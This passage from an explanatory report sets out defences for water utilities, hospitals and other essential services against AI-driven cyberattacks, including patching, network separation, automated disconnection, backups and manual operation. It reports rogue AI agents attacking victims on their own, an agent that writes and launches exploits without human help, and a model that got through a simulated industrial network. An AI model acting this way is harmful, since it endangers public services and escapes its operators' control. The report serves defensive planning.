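Defenders can currently detect attacks by watching for bursts of activity, because attack tools are noisy. In one attack, a group linked to China caused more than 151,000 failed logins, at up to 2,900 a minute, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The UK's NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. A rogue agent may also be quiet, like the one in the Medicare portal. It therefore makes sense to start with measures that work even if nobody notices the attack.

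### Fewer systems on the internet

The Iran-linked hackers attacked programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps. The National's *Iranian hackers aim at critical US infrastructure, FBI warns* (2026) reports that some of these attacks disrupted operations and cost the victims money. The FBI advised owners to disconnect the controllers from the public internet. Disconnecting them blocks an attacker's most direct route to the equipment, but engineers who used to adjust pumps from home may have to drive to the site.

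According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications, exploiting remote services, sending phishing messages, or misusing valid accounts. Taking systems offline helps against the first two, but phishing and account misuse call for stronger logins and accounts with limited permissions.

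Small organisations can no longer rely on being overlooked. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that skilled human attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. Agents are cheap enough to run that attackers can use them to search anyone's forgotten websites and old code. A rogue agent may also choose a victim that no thief would want, as happened with the German wiki.

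An assessor can test this measure by giving an outside team only the organisation's name and asking the team to list every system it can reach. Each system on the list that is missing from the organisation's own inventory counts as a failure, as does any industrial controller.

### Faster patching

Attackers can also study updates to find the weaknesses they fix. Google's investigators found a server running a program that compares popular web applications before and after a patch. The program works out what the patch fixed, writes an attack and launches it without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Each day's delay in installing a patch is therefore riskier than it used to be. Patching can't help with zero-day attacks, which exploit weaknesses before a fix exists. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026,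 compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. In the first of two British pilots, staff at nine government departments used AI models to search the government's public code. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports 407 findings from £13,000 of model usage, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time.

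The two pilots found 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of code, according to *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI* (Moise, 2026). One weakness might have let an outsider run malicious code on a government service. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reports that the government fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 1,352. The government is spending another £24 million to extend the work.

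The results are impressive for the price, but the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that "finding isn’t the same as fixing". In the first pilot, the models flagged possible weaknesses faster than people could check them. Experts cited in IT之家's *英国政府用 AI 对计算机系统进行安全测试，揪出 1300 多个安全漏洞* add that occasional scans can't keep up with attackers who search constantly.

A department also can't tell from the total how many weaknesses remain, but it could estimate this by having two teams search the same code separately. If one finds 100 weaknesses, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists, the code probably contains about 200 (100 × 80 ÷ 40). Together the teams have found 140, so about 60 remain. The true number is likely to be higher if the teams use similar models, because they will tend to miss the same weaknesses.

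Hurried patching can disrupt services. American officials blamed the outages of November 2026 on a push to fix weaknesses, so a hospital should try an update on one machine before installing it everywhere. To check how quickly a hospital patches, an assessor can pick five recent critical updates and compare each one's release date with the date it was installed on every machine that needed it. The slowest machine matters more than the average, because an intruder can get in through a single unpatched machine.

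### Separate networks

Some industrial and medical equipment is too old to update. Its owner can put it on a separate network so that an intruder in the office email can't easily reach the turbines or scanners. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX* describes attacks in which ordinary barriers of this kind worked. In some, the stolen account lacked the necessary permissions, and in others protective software stopped the agents from moving to another machine.

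Barriers may only delay a capable model, such as the version of Mythos Preview that got through AISI's simulated industrial network in May. The separation between networks also tends to weaken as suppliers ask for remote access and staff add shortcuts. The assessor should try to reach a pump controller from an ordinary office computer, then try again with a supplier's account.

### When the decision takes an hour

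Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline can take an hour. In a hypothetical case, an agent logs in to a water company's systems with a leaked password at 2.00 am, and an alert follows at 2.01.

The timings for the agent's later actions come from separate real cases. In the fastest case Microsoft reported, an agent went from searching for leaked keys to stealing data in five minutes. In a campaign that Google and others studied, attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first account to deep access, but once took 15 minutes.

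| Who decides to disconnect | Time of disconnection | Data theft at 2.05 | Deep access at 2.15 (fastest case) | Deep access at 6.00 (usual case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2.02 | In time | In time | In time |
| The person on call | 2.11 | Too late | In time | In time |
| Managers, after an hour | 3.01 | Too late | 46 minutes too late | In time |

An hour is quick enough for the usual case, so a company that has dealt with a few ordinary intrusions may think its procedure works. But in the fastest case, the agent has deep access for 46 minutes. @IT reports one burst of 27 actions in 23 seconds, a rate that would allow more than 3,200 actions in that time. Even the person on call is too late to stop the data theft. Only automatic disconnection or an account with narrower access would have prevented it.

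But letting software disconnect everything would be dangerous. Rik Ferguson of the security firm Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in industrial and medical systems "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself". The NCSC recommends identifying and automating the lowest-risk actions, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. The water company could let software suspend a single account and let the person on call cut the office network off from the internet. Only the shift manager at the plant would be able to stop the pumps.

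Thomas notes that someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 am may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the supply. An engineer should list those systems in advance. The assessor can then phone at night with a simulated alert, time how long it takes to disconnect the office network, and check that the water is still flowing.

### Backups and manual operation

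According to Alston & Bird's *FBI Launches Operation Winter SHIELD*, intruders often attack backups early, so the FBI wants organisations to keep offline copies that nobody can alter and to practise restoring them. An online backup service can also give intruders a way in. The group that used ARTEX in the break-in at ConnectWise Cloud Backup also tried to log in to more than 2,250 customers' systems.

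An assessor should ask an administrator to use an office computer to try to delete the newest offline backup. The attempt should fail. Staff should then restore one essential system on an empty machine while the assessor times them. They also need to check the restored system for hidden access left by an intruder, since last week's backup may include it.

Manual operation can keep water and power running when every other measure has failed, though it doesn't prevent attacks. At level 4, when networks may be down for days, it could matter more than all the other measures. Franco suggests that poor preparation for shutting down and restarting by hand may have been a key lapse in the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the largest American pipeline for refined fuel. He recommends having three fallbacks for each essential system, as the US military does.

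To test this, a water company should run one pumping station without its computers for a full shift, with the staff normally on duty. The assessor should also count how many other people could do the job. If a station needs two people on each of three daily shifts, 30 trained people can keep only five stations running, and a company with 20 stations would have to choose which districts get water.

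### How prepared essential services are

Figures on attacks are easier to interpret than figures on preparation, though an organisation missing from them may have good defences or may not have noticed the intruder. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blames years of neglected maintenance and a failure to put even basic protections in place.

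One campaign gives a rough idea of how well defences hold. CrowdStrike says a group linked to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and that it confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, or less than 5%. Nine is a minimum, because some victims may not have found the intruders. Most of the targets were government and defence bodies, which probably have more security staff than a county hospital.

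Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney told Regan that small and medium-sized businesses that had invested too little would be "like sitting ducks". Louis Eichenbaum of the security firm ColorTokens told Zurier that a rural hospital or water utility may have only a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. Both descriptions are plausible, but neither comes with data, and Eichenbaum's company sells security products. In May 2026 the American Hospital Association (AHA) and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, announced a programme to help hospitals assess their readiness, although self-assessment is weaker evidence than a timed test.

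A regulator could get better evidence by running the tests at 100 utilities chosen at random. If 60 passed, probably between 50% and 70% of utilities nationwide would pass. At six working days per utility, the tests would take 600 working days, or about a year's work for three inspectors.

Thomas and Eichenbaum want the federal government to fund monitoring that small operators can share. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, which a small utility can't afford. If 50 utilities shared the desk, each would pay a tenth of one salary. But an AI that attacked all 50 on the same night would overwhelm the desk, so each utility would still need someone able to disconnect its own systems.

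### Civil defence

Franco also wants the public to prepare. He proposes training volunteers in first aid and rescue, storing food, fuel and medicine locally, and sending out advice leaflets. Hospitals would prepare to treat mass casualties even if their computer systems were damaged, and the government would encourage households to buy generators, solar panels and batteries. He says Sweden and Taiwan already have comprehensive programmes.

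He gives no costs, but they would differ greatly. If a leaflet cost $1 and a home battery $10,000, to use invented prices, supplying a million households would cost $1 million for leaflets and $10 billion for batteries. Both would also help in a storm, as with the no-regret measures from RAND's exercise, but at that price the batteries would need a much stronger justification than the risk of a rogue AI. A government could start with leaflets and hospital drills, and buy batteries first for people who depend on medical equipment at home.
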